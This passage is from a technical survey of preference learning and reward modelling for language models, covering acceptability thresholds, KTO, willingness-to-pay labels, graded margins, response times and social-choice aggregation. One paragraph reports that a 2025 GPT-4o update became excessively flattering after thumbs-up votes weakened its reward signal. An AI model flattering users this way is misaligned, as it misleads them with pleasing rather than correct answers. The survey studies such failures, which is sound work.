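The thresholds helped most when the other models did badly and made almost no difference in the last row. Fang and colleagues also used the 3-billion models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then judged the picks with a larger reward model. The two-threshold versions picked better answers than the others. Their picks improved further when they subtracted a multiple of the spread from the mean, which penalises answers whose quality is uncertain.

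The threshold labels came from a Skywork reward model or from two DeepSeek models that rated each answer on six criteria, not from people. The researchers subtracted the average score and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Zero therefore marks the average score that another AI system gave to answers in the training data. If every answer in the data were bad, a quarter of them would still reach the upper threshold. If the external model had learned from comparisons, its scores would include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would carry over into the labels.

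The labels also contain information that the comparisons lacked. The Skywork model scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, more than any model trained with its labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning from a better judge. That can't explain all of the improvement, because some models trained with the weaker DeepSeek judge's labels scored higher than the judge's own 81.7 per cent. The experiments didn't include a Bradley–Terry model that also learned from the external scores, which would have been a fairer comparison.

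### Good and bad labels on single answers

A simpler approach is to ask people whether each answer is good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy directly on these labels. It uses the same implicit reward as DPO, and training pushes this reward above a reference point for good answers and below it for bad ones.

In theory, the reference point is the policy's divergence from the reference model, not a human standard of quality. In practice, the algorithm estimates this divergence by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, and uses one value for the whole batch.

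Ethayarajh and colleagues derived most of their labels from comparisons, marking every preferred answer as good and every rejected one as bad, which they call "a naive assumption". If both answers to the election question are wrong, the less implausible one is still labelled good. KTO still matched or beat DPO in models of one to 30 billion parameters, so good and bad labels can be enough to train a useful policy. But these labels contain no more information about acceptability than the original comparisons. The researchers also prove that the prompt constant, which comparisons can't detect, changes each answer's value relative to a fixed reference point.

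The method in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) has a similar limitation. It learns a cutoff that separates winning from losing answers in paired data, then uses that cutoff to label single answers. An answer passes if it resembles past winners, even if those winners were not good enough.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses labels that come closer to an outside standard, marking answers as bad, normal or good. For each answer, the reward model assigns a probability to every score from 1 to 9, and training pushes bad answers towards 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. When experts picked 100 good and 100 bad answers, the model mostly put them in the right ranges. The training had mixed effects on accuracy at comparing pairs of answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 66.1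 to 67.3 per cent on a benchmark of checkable answers but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 per cent on RewardBench. The researchers suspect the fall came from their general-purpose labels, which an AI model assigned and people corrected only lightly.

Companies can also collect labels from ordinary use, but a user who doesn't react to an answer may still have liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers users who copy an answer, which they do only if they like it and also bother to copy it. If users copy 12 per cent of answers, they might like 60 per cent and copy a fifth of those, or like 15 per cent and copy four fifths. We can't tell how many answers they like unless we know how often they copy the ones they like.

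Explicit votes can cause problems too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using several new signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the model became excessively flattering. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI judged that several changes may have contributed in combination. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased the user, but a flattering answer can please the user without being correct.

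### What the zero measures

When people do supply the rejections, an answer scores zero if they are indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. The score is the answer's quality minus the bar people set for that prompt. Rho and Lee call this bar C(x) and expect it to be higher for a factual question than for a creative task. Suppose a medical answer has a quality of 4 and people require 3.5, while a poem has a quality of 2 and people require 1. The poem scores 1 and the medical answer 0.5, although the poem's quality is lower. We can therefore use these scores to decide whether to show each answer, but not to rank the two by quality. The prompt constant, which used to be arbitrary, is now minus the bar, but we still don't know its value.

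The bar also depends on what people think will happen if they reject every answer. An annotator who expects a human expert to take over may reject an answer that they would accept if the alternative were no help. Telling annotators what the alternative is would make the bar easier to interpret. People also differ in where they set the bar, as they do with rating scales.

The standard for a good enough answer can change even while the answers stay the same. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that users judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. If we treat every other vote as an acceptance and the two answers as equally good, the outside-option formula gives those answers a score of 1.0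 in the earlier period and 0.5 in the later one. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

Harder prompts explain little of the rise. After the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversations, the share still rose by 1.57 points a month. New voters don't fully explain it either, since the share rose by 1.90 points a month within votes from the same network address. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. We can't tell from the data whether voters demanded more or noticed more flaws, but either would lower the scores of unchanged answers.

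Chen and colleagues show that fixed reference models can correct for most of this drift. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the votes on pairs that did. This reduced the average rise across 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer who pools acceptability labels from different years could make a similar correction by having annotators judge some of the same answers each time. But if users' needs have grown, the correction hides a real fall in satisfaction, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

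## What is lost when the strength of preference is not recorded?

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot. Version A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while version B still makes the error but gives slightly better-written answers to two other prompts. Annotators who compare the answers record one win for A and two for B, so the developer will release B if they choose by counting wins.

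*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives this example numerical values, which the comparisons do not record. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is ahead by 100 to 0.4.

The numbers wouldn't matter if the developer could build a model that gives A's medical answer and B's other two. Training often can't do this, because the same weights produce all the answers and the penalty limits how much the model can change. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had made tradeoffs between prompts without any data on which mattered more.

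### Why no method can always choose the right model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only the order of answers within each prompt can always choose the preferred model. The proof needs just two models, M and N, that differ on two prompts. M gives the better answer to the first prompt and N to the second. Now imagine two developers who value these leads differently:

| | First developer | Second developer |
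|---|---|---|
| Value of M's lead on the first prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Value of N's lead on the second prompt | 1 | 3 |
| Preferred model | M | N |

The two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons would be identical no matter how many they made. Any method that uses only these comparisons, whether RLHF, DPO or another, must therefore produce the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model. Adding choices between lotteries over answers to a single prompt would not help, because the developers could agree on all of those too.

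The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a method may still choose well most of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise argues that comparisons can't identify exactly which answer is best for a group of people, but that a policy trained on them may still come close.

### A common unit is enough

A companion result shows what information would be sufficient. If a developer's preferences between models meet the usual conditions of expected utility theory, there is a reward function that ranks the models by their average reward on each prompt, added up over all prompts. Two reward functions r and r′ rank all models the same way exactly when

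r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x)

where a is a positive number that is the same for every prompt. The term b(x) is the prompt constant, which is harmless here because every model has to answer every prompt. If we add 1,000 to the rewards of both medical answers, the totals become 1,100 for A and 1,000.4 for B, and A still leads by 99.6.

The factor a is harmless only if it is the same for every prompt. Suppose we multiply the medical rewards by 0.001 and leave the others unchanged. The correction is now worth 0.1, and B leads by 0.4 to 0.1, although the better answer to each prompt is the same as before.

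To choose between models, a developer needs to know the size of the gaps between answers to each prompt, measured in the same unit across prompts. Filtering a pool of answers to different prompts also requires knowing each answer's absolute level.

### Do noisy choices already show the strength?

The theorem treats each comparison as a fixed fact about which answer is better. A defender of the Bradley–Terry model could reply that people's choices vary, and that how often they choose one answer over another indicates how much better they think it is. If the logistic curve is right and the noise is the same on every prompt, enough repeated choices will determine every gap between answers in a common unit, and the companion result shows that nothing more is needed. The dispute is therefore about whether the noise is the same on every prompt.

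Whitfill and Slocum argue that the level of agreement about a preference doesn't show how strong the preference is. They compare a spelling mistake with a dangerous medical error. If nearly everyone notices both, the Bradley–Terry model rates them as about equally serious, even though people agree about the spelling mistake because it is easy to see, not because it matters much.

They also point out that a dataset with one choice per pair has no share to convert into a gap.

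A third argument is weaker. When Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much each improvement was worth, the values clustered more tightly around the centre than they would in a logistic distribution. They treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry, but the model's logistic curve describes how judgements of one pair vary, not how gaps in value vary from pair to pair.

### Asking for a price

Economists often measure the strength of a preference by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get one thing instead of another. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to pick the better of two answers and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one.

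The resulting dataset has more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The five annotators, some undergraduates and some freelancers, reported that naming a price took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing.

In one example with a high price (6.34 after rescaling), the user asked about common data structures. The preferred answer explained several, while the rejected one was a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low price (0.13), both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the preferred one was more formal and informative.

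To train on the prices, the researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error. If w is the price of moving from answer y to answer y′, training minimises

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum also made a version of DPO, called CDPO, that uses the policy's implicit rewards in this formula. The prices don't identify the prompt constants, but these constants don't matter for choosing between models. They prove that, with enough accurate prices, maximising the learned reward always selects the best available model.

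### Do prices lead to better models?

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge which model they preferred overall. Training started from an even mix of the two models and could only change the proportions. In this setting, DPO always moves towards the model with more wins, while CDPO moves towards the one whose improvements have the higher total price. In the medical example, DPO would move towards B and CDPO towards A.

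Across 401 cases, CDPO chose the model that people preferred 90.3 per cent of the time, and DPO did so 83.3 per cent of the time. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, with some overlap because both counted as right when the person was indifferent. Counting wins therefore usually picked the right model, but when the prices favoured a different one, that model was usually the right choice. The result may somewhat overstate CDPO's advantage, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

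A second experiment used simulated judgements on UltraFeedback. A reward model scored both answers in each pair. CDPO received the exact difference between the scores, while DPO received only its sign. Mistral-7B's average reward was 50 per cent higher with CDPO, which did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Real prices are much noisier than these exact differences, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what strength information can add.

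The last experiment trained the same model on the human prices:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, where the difference was mainly substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference was mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
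| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, CDPO had about the same overall accuracy but did better on expensive and substantive differences and worse on style. The evidence that it produces a better chatbot is weak. The increase from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent is large in relative terms, but both models lost more than nine times out of ten, and the paper reports no margin of error for the difference.

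The results also depended heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO favoured the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time and DPO 50 per cent. With β at 0.25, both did so only 34 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. CDPO still scored higher than DPO on the price-weighted measure at all three settings.

A developer who trains on prices must also keep their scale through the later stages. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would discard it.

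### What a price measures

Participants in the study said what they would pay but never paid anything. Economists prefer methods in which people sometimes have to pay what they offered, but this is difficult to arrange for chatbot answers. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. Exaggeration is also harmless if it is uniform, because doubling the stated payment for every improvement doubles all the gaps and leaves the best model the same. It would do harm if people exaggerated more for some kinds of prompt, for example because offering very little for medical accuracy feels wrong.

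The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, however much they have already offered. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) examines a related measure, the payment a person would accept to switch to the other option. If extra dollars aren't all worth the same, this measure can rank two cases in the wrong order, and the risk is greatest when the amounts are small.

A dollar is also worth more to some people than to others. One annotator might offer $1 for an improvement and a richer one $10, although both care about it equally. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, which removes such differences. Like subtracting each annotator's average rating, this division can also remove a real difference. It does so if one annotator happened to judge more serious prompts. Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences as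 those of a single developer, which avoids the separate question of whether all annotators should count equally.

Individual prices are noisy as well. Only one person priced each pair in the training data, so pricing errors don't average out within a pair. On a small set that several annotators judged, their labels agreed about 67 per cent of the time. Annotators also have to price errors that would harm somebody else, and may not know how dangerous those errors are.

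### Graded labels

Many datasets already record whether one answer is judged slightly or much better than another. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) argues that such labels of preference strength are easier to give than exact values, and models a "strong" preference as a gap in quality above a fixed threshold.

A fixed threshold can supply the missing unit. Let the threshold be 1, and let q be the noise scale for the prompt. If the gap between two answers is d, the logistic curve gives

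log-odds of preferring the better answer = d/q

log-odds of strongly preferring it = (d − 1)/q

Suppose that on one prompt, 90 per cent of people prefer the better answer and 75 per cent strongly prefer it. The log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10, so 1/q is 1.10 and d is 2. On another prompt, 90 per cent again prefer the better answer, but only 10 per cent strongly prefer it. The log-odds are 2.20 and −2.20, so 1/q is 4.39 and d is 0.5. The graded labels show that the first gap is four times as large as the second, but the two would look equal in plain comparisons.

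This works only if "strong" means the same difference in quality on every prompt. If people instead say "strong" when they feel sure, the threshold would be a fixed number of noise units, and the second log-odds would be d/q minus a constant. The plain choices already determine d/q, so the graded labels would add no information.

### When margins identify the noise scale

The example relied on many judgements of the same pair. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out when known margins are enough in general. They convert each strength label into a margin c in units of quality and give each comparison the score

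t = (d − c)/q

Suppose we know every score for a prompt and want to find the gaps and q. We can't do this with only one pair of answers and one margin. If the margin and the score are both 1, the gap could be 2 with a noise scale of 1, or 3 with a noise scale of 2.

Suppose we compare all three pairs of answers A, B and C, and the true gaps are 3 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 5 between A and C. If q is 2 and all three margins are 1, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 2. Someone who guesses that q is 4 would infer gaps of 5, 3 and 9. But the first two gaps must add up to the third, and the inferred gaps do so only when q = 2.

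If the margins are 1, 1 and 2 instead, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. A guess of q = 4 now gives gaps of 5, 3 and 8, which add up, and any other guess also gives gaps that add up. This is because the margins add up just as quality differences do (1 + 1 = 2), so a change in the gaps can compensate for any change in q.

Khorasani and colleagues prove the general rule that the scores determine the noise scale and the gaps unless we can give each answer a number such that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two answers compared. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 work for margins of 1, 1 and 2, but no numbers work for margins of 1, 1 and 1. In the comparison graph, this means we need a loop around which the margins do not cancel. A single link has no loop, but two different margins on the same pair form one, which is why the 90 and 75 per cent in the earlier example were enough.

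Prompts in real datasets almost never meet this condition. In HelpSteer2, all but one of 6,765 prompts have a single pair of answers, and none meets the condition. In HelpSteer3, a larger successor, 12 of 22,756 prompts meet it. Even for those 12, the dataset doesn't contain the scores that the theorem assumes.

The researchers therefore train a small network to predict a noise scale from features of the prompt, pooling information from all the prompts. They don't claim that it recovers the true noise, since it may also pick up errors in the models used to fit it. To see whether it helps anyway, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 and had a Skywork reward model compare its answers with those of a DPO-trained version:

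| Training method | Win rate against DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate against DPO, 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with strength margins | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins, length normalisation and learned noise scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The learned scale accounts for much of the improvement, but each result comes from a single training run. In a one-billion-parameter model, margins alone made almost no difference, with win rates of 50.5 and 50.6 per cent.

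Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether the strength labels in HelpSteer3 are informative. They set aside one annotator's judgement of each pair and kept the pairs on which the remaining annotators agreed. The judgement they had set aside matched the others 96.4 per cent of the time when the remaining annotators reported weak preferences, and 100 per cent of the time when they reported medium or strong ones. The labels therefore predict agreement, but this doesn't show that a label of 3 means three times as much as a label of 1, which is how the training method treats it. It also doesn't show whether a strong label reflects a larger gap in quality or just less doubt.

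### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this regularity in *Time will tell*. They start from the problem that choices don't even reveal which option a person prefers on average if we assume only that the noise averages zero. Suppose A leads B by 1 in 60 per cent of choices and trails by 3 in the other 40 per cent. A is chosen more often, but its average lead is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

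Response times can rule out this kind of asymmetry if a larger lead, in either direction, always produces a faster choice. In the example, the fastest choices would then all be for B, a sign that B wins by larger amounts. Under the same assumption, the theorem implies that if people have chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline, then A must be at least as good as B on average.

The proof uses the fact that every deadline corresponds to some size of lead, v. The choices for A before that deadline are those in which A led by more than v, and the choices for B are those in which B did. A's average lead equals the integral, over all positive v, of

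P(A leads by more than v) − P(B leads by more than v)

If this difference is never negative, the average can't be negative either. For this argument, we only need to know that larger leads go with shorter times, not the exact relation between them.

If we also assume that the noise is symmetric, we can use response times to tell which of two gaps is larger. Suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time, with an average lead of d. By symmetry, A leads by more than 2d as often as it trails, which is 20 per cent of the time. These choices are the fastest quarter of A's wins, so the slowest of them corresponds to a lead of 2d. For another pair that splits 60 to 40, the choice that corresponds to twice the average lead is the slowest in the fastest two thirds of the wins. The pair with the shorter of these two response times has the larger gap.

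Timing people's choices could rank preference gaps across different prompts if the relation between gap and response time is the same for all of them. That is doubtful when answers differ in length, because longer answers take more time to read. We would also need many timed choices for each pair.

Even a perfect ranking of the gaps might not settle which version is better. Suppose we know only that the medical gap is larger than either of the two gaps in style. The gaps could be 5, 2 and 2, in which case version A is better, or 3, 2 and 2, in which case version B is. Comparisons with intermediate answers would narrow down the sizes of the gaps, as they do in Debreu's method for building a scale.

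### Learning from a ranking of comparisons

*ResponseRank* is a training method that needs only one judgement per pair and a rough indicator of preference strength, such as response time. It groups comparisons for which the indicator should mean the same thing, such as those made by one annotator on texts of similar length. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger reward gaps. Every ranking ends with an extra item whose gap is fixed at zero, so the preferred answer in each pair must also score higher than the rejected one. If a group contains a single comparison, the loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss.

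The method assumes that within each group a stronger indicator means a larger gap, but not that indicators are comparable between groups. In simulations where response times depended on the gaps, it matched Bradley–Terry's performance using 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. They used one of the four judgements as the label and tried several indicators of strength. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 runs.

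| Indicator used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than using no ranking. The recorded times included the time annotators spent answering several other questions about each pair, such as explaining their choice. Response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length, but for a typical annotator its correlation with agreement was only −0.08. A simpler task that records only the time of the choice might give better results. Using the preference strength that annotators stated helped slightly, but the gain over Bradley–Terry was small enough to be chance.

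Agreement worked best, but it requires several judgements per pair. It also largely measures how consistently people choose, so it has the same weakness as the Bradley–Terry model. Four annotators will probably agree about the spelling mistake as readily as about the medical error. RewardBench 2 would not reveal this problem because it tests how well a reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt.

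## What do pooled comparisons from different people leave undetermined?

Most preference datasets pool choices from many people, and the usual methods fit them as if they came from one noisy judge. When the choices conflict, the pooled shares don't show whether people are unsure or want different things. Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of all choices. At least two very different populations could produce that result:

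- In a lukewarm population, everyone slightly prefers A. Each person's score for A is 0.405 above their score for B, so with logistic noise they choose A 60 per cent of the time.
- In a divided population, 60 per cent of people always choose A and gain 1 from getting it instead of B. The other 40 per cent always choose B and gain 5 from getting it instead of A.

If each person chooses once, the two datasets look the same however many people take part, and a Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by 0.405 in both. In the lukewarm population, giving everyone A instead of B brings an average benefit of 0.405. In the divided population, 60% of people gain 1 and 40% lose 5, so the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 and B is better on average.

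### Asking the same person twice

Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish a lukewarm population, in which everyone chooses A 60 per cent of the time, from a divided one, in which 60 per cent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. Lukewarm people would contradict themselves 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while divided people never would. Comparing answers from two different people would not distinguish the populations, because two people disagree 48 per cent of the time in both.

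Stable disagreement can be measured by the variance, across people, of each person's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, in general, this variance is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. It is 0 in the lukewarm population and 0.96 in the divided one.

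Forced choices can also hide people who have no preference. If 20 per cent of people always choose A and the other 80 per cent pick at random, A again wins 60 per cent of the time. A "no preference" option would reveal the size of the indifferent group. Saravanan and colleagues show that measuring indifference and stable disagreement together requires both this option and repeated questions. Their proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know that person's leaning. If annotators instead remember and repeat their first answers, a population with weak preferences would look divided.

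Asking people repeatedly still doesn't measure how much they benefit. If A's supporters gained 5 and B's supporters gained 1, everyone would choose as before, but A would be ahead by 2.6. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how strongly each person feels and have a way to compare that strength between people.

### Every person has their own zero and unit

Even unlimited choices from each person would not show how one person's scores compare with another's, because choices don't fix the zero or the unit of anyone's scores, and both can differ from person to person. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

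Whether the zero and unit of each person's scores matter depends on the rule we use to combine the scores. In the 1970s, Amartya Sen, and later Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, classified such rules by which changes to people's scores leave the outcome the same. In an example adapted from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, answer C scores 2 for each of two people, and answer D scores 3 for the first person and 1 for the second. The table shows which answer wins under four rules, and what happens when we change the second person's zero or unit.

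| Rule | Original scores | Second person's scores plus 10 | Second person's scores times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count votes | Tie, 1–1 | Tie, 1–1 | Tie, 1–1 |
| Add the scores | Tie, 4–4 | Tie, 14–14 | C, 8–6 |
| Multiply the scores | C, 4–3 | D, 33–24 | C, 12–9 |
| Compare the lowest scores | C, 2–1 | D, 3–2 | D, 3–2 |

Counting votes doesn't require knowing the zero or the unit of each person's scores. Adding the scores requires a common unit, but the zeros don't matter because shifting one person's zero changes every outcome's total by the same amount. Multiplying the scores, a rule known as Nash welfare, requires a meaningful zero for each person but not a common unit. Comparing the lowest scores requires both a common zero and a common unit, because we have to know who is worse off.

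An option to reject every answer can give each person a zero, which Nash welfare requires, but it doesn't show that two people at zero are equally well off. A common unit has to come from a judgement or convention about how much each person should count. One convention is to give everyone's scores the same range. Another is to assume everyone has the same noise scale, but then a careful annotator appears to care more than a careless one.

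### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's choices also adopts a rule for combining their preferences, usually without deliberately choosing it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The paper proves that when choices depend on hidden context, pooled Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average share of choices that an answer wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a separate score for each answer.

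At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so of any two answers, the one with the higher actual average must have the higher score.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. B therefore gets the highest fitted score (0.31, against 0 for A and −1.24 for C), although most people prefer A to B.

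| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

C might be a slightly worse copy of B. Without C, A would have come first, so a language model that happens to write two versions of B can reverse the ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proposed correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide which answers count as similar.

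People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50 per cent, and A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same suitably regular distribution for every answer. In their example of a mismatch, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80 per cent of students and raises it by 20 for the other 20 per cent, it raises average utility by 3.2, but students prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons. The researchers also prove that no deterministic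 method can recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons in every case.

In their experiment, the hidden context was the annotators' instructions. Anthropic's public preference data combines comparisons where people chose the more helpful answer with comparisons where they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

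They also trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores. One was a Gaussian reward model, which gives a mean and a spread, and the other gave probabilities for a fixed set of scores. In the cautious versions, they ranked each answer by the score that only 1 per cent of its distribution falls below.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
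|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The distributions also showed the conflict without labels for the instructions. In the version with a mean and a spread, differences between answers explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on each kind of judgement separately, but only 53 per cent when they trained on both.

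Ranking answers by the low end of their score distributions reduced the failures, but it is another choice about whose judgement should count. It favours answers that nobody scores very low, much like the rule that compares the lowest scores. The experiment tested only the reward models' rankings, not chatbots trained on them.

### Can the data reveal the groups?

If a developer could work out which kinds of people are in the data, it could train for each group or decide how much each group counts. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one comparison per person is not enough to identify these groups. In their model, a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights differ between people.

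Suppose the only feature is formality, and half of the people give it a weight of 2 and the other half −2. In any pair, one half prefers the more formal outcome exactly as strongly as the other half prefers the less formal one, so the pooled choices split evenly. They would also split evenly if the weights were 1 and −1, or if nobody cared about formality.

Asking each person to pick the best of three answers reveals the groups. If the answers have formality levels of −1, 0 and 1, people with a weight of 2 pick the most formal answer 86.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.7 per cent and the least formal 1.6 per cent. People with a weight of −2 show the reverse pattern, so the middle answer gets 11.7 per cent of the pooled choices. If nobody cared about formality, the middle answer would get a third.

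Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues that generalises this. With unlimited people and enough variety in the answers' features, having each person choose once among three answers is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The result assumes that scores are linear in known features, that the noise is logistic, and that people's weights are unrelated to the prompts they see. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per person can also be enough under mild structural conditions. In the formality example, the same people would keep choosing the formal answers.

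These results don't solve the problem of interpersonal comparison. The model uses the same noise scale for everyone, so all the weights are in units of noise. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a compromise policy that minimises the largest loss to any group, relative to the best policy for that group, but which group loses most depends on that shared unit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* instead aims for the highest average reward across types of user, and also concludes that this requires more information about the annotators.

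A reward model's fit to pooled choices may not reveal that it has missed differences between groups of people. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, demonstrates this with two simulated groups that have opposing preferences over five attributes. The pooled model gave every attribute a weight close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups, about eight times as large. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the diversity of the groups increased from 0 to 3 on the paper's scale.

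Because the groups were simulated, these figures show how large a hidden error can be, not how often it occurs. The position paper asks researchers who claim to serve diverse users to report four things:

- which subgroups the data contain
- what the data imply about preferences within each subgroup
- how much the data leave unidentified
- how far the results depend on the assumed mix of subgroups

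### How much average benefit can pooling lose?

Even if pooled comparisons can't identify the policy with the highest average utility, a method might still find one that is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly this can go for a single prompt. They give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that

P(a person chooses A over B) = σ(k · (u(A) − u(B)))

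where σ is the logistic function and k, which is the same for everyone, sets how consistently people choose. With k = 5, someone who gets 1 from A and 0 from B chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time. The common range and the common k settle the question of interpersonal comparison by assumption.

A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns. The ratio is calculated for the worst possible population, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

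The table shows how distortion grows when k is large. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. "Free" means that the policy can diverge from the reference model by any amount, and "limited" means that this divergence is capped.

| Method | Free policy | Limited policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
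| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, at most of order k² | Can grow exponentially with k; no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exact form of the k/2 bound is (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)), which is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.53 for k = 5.

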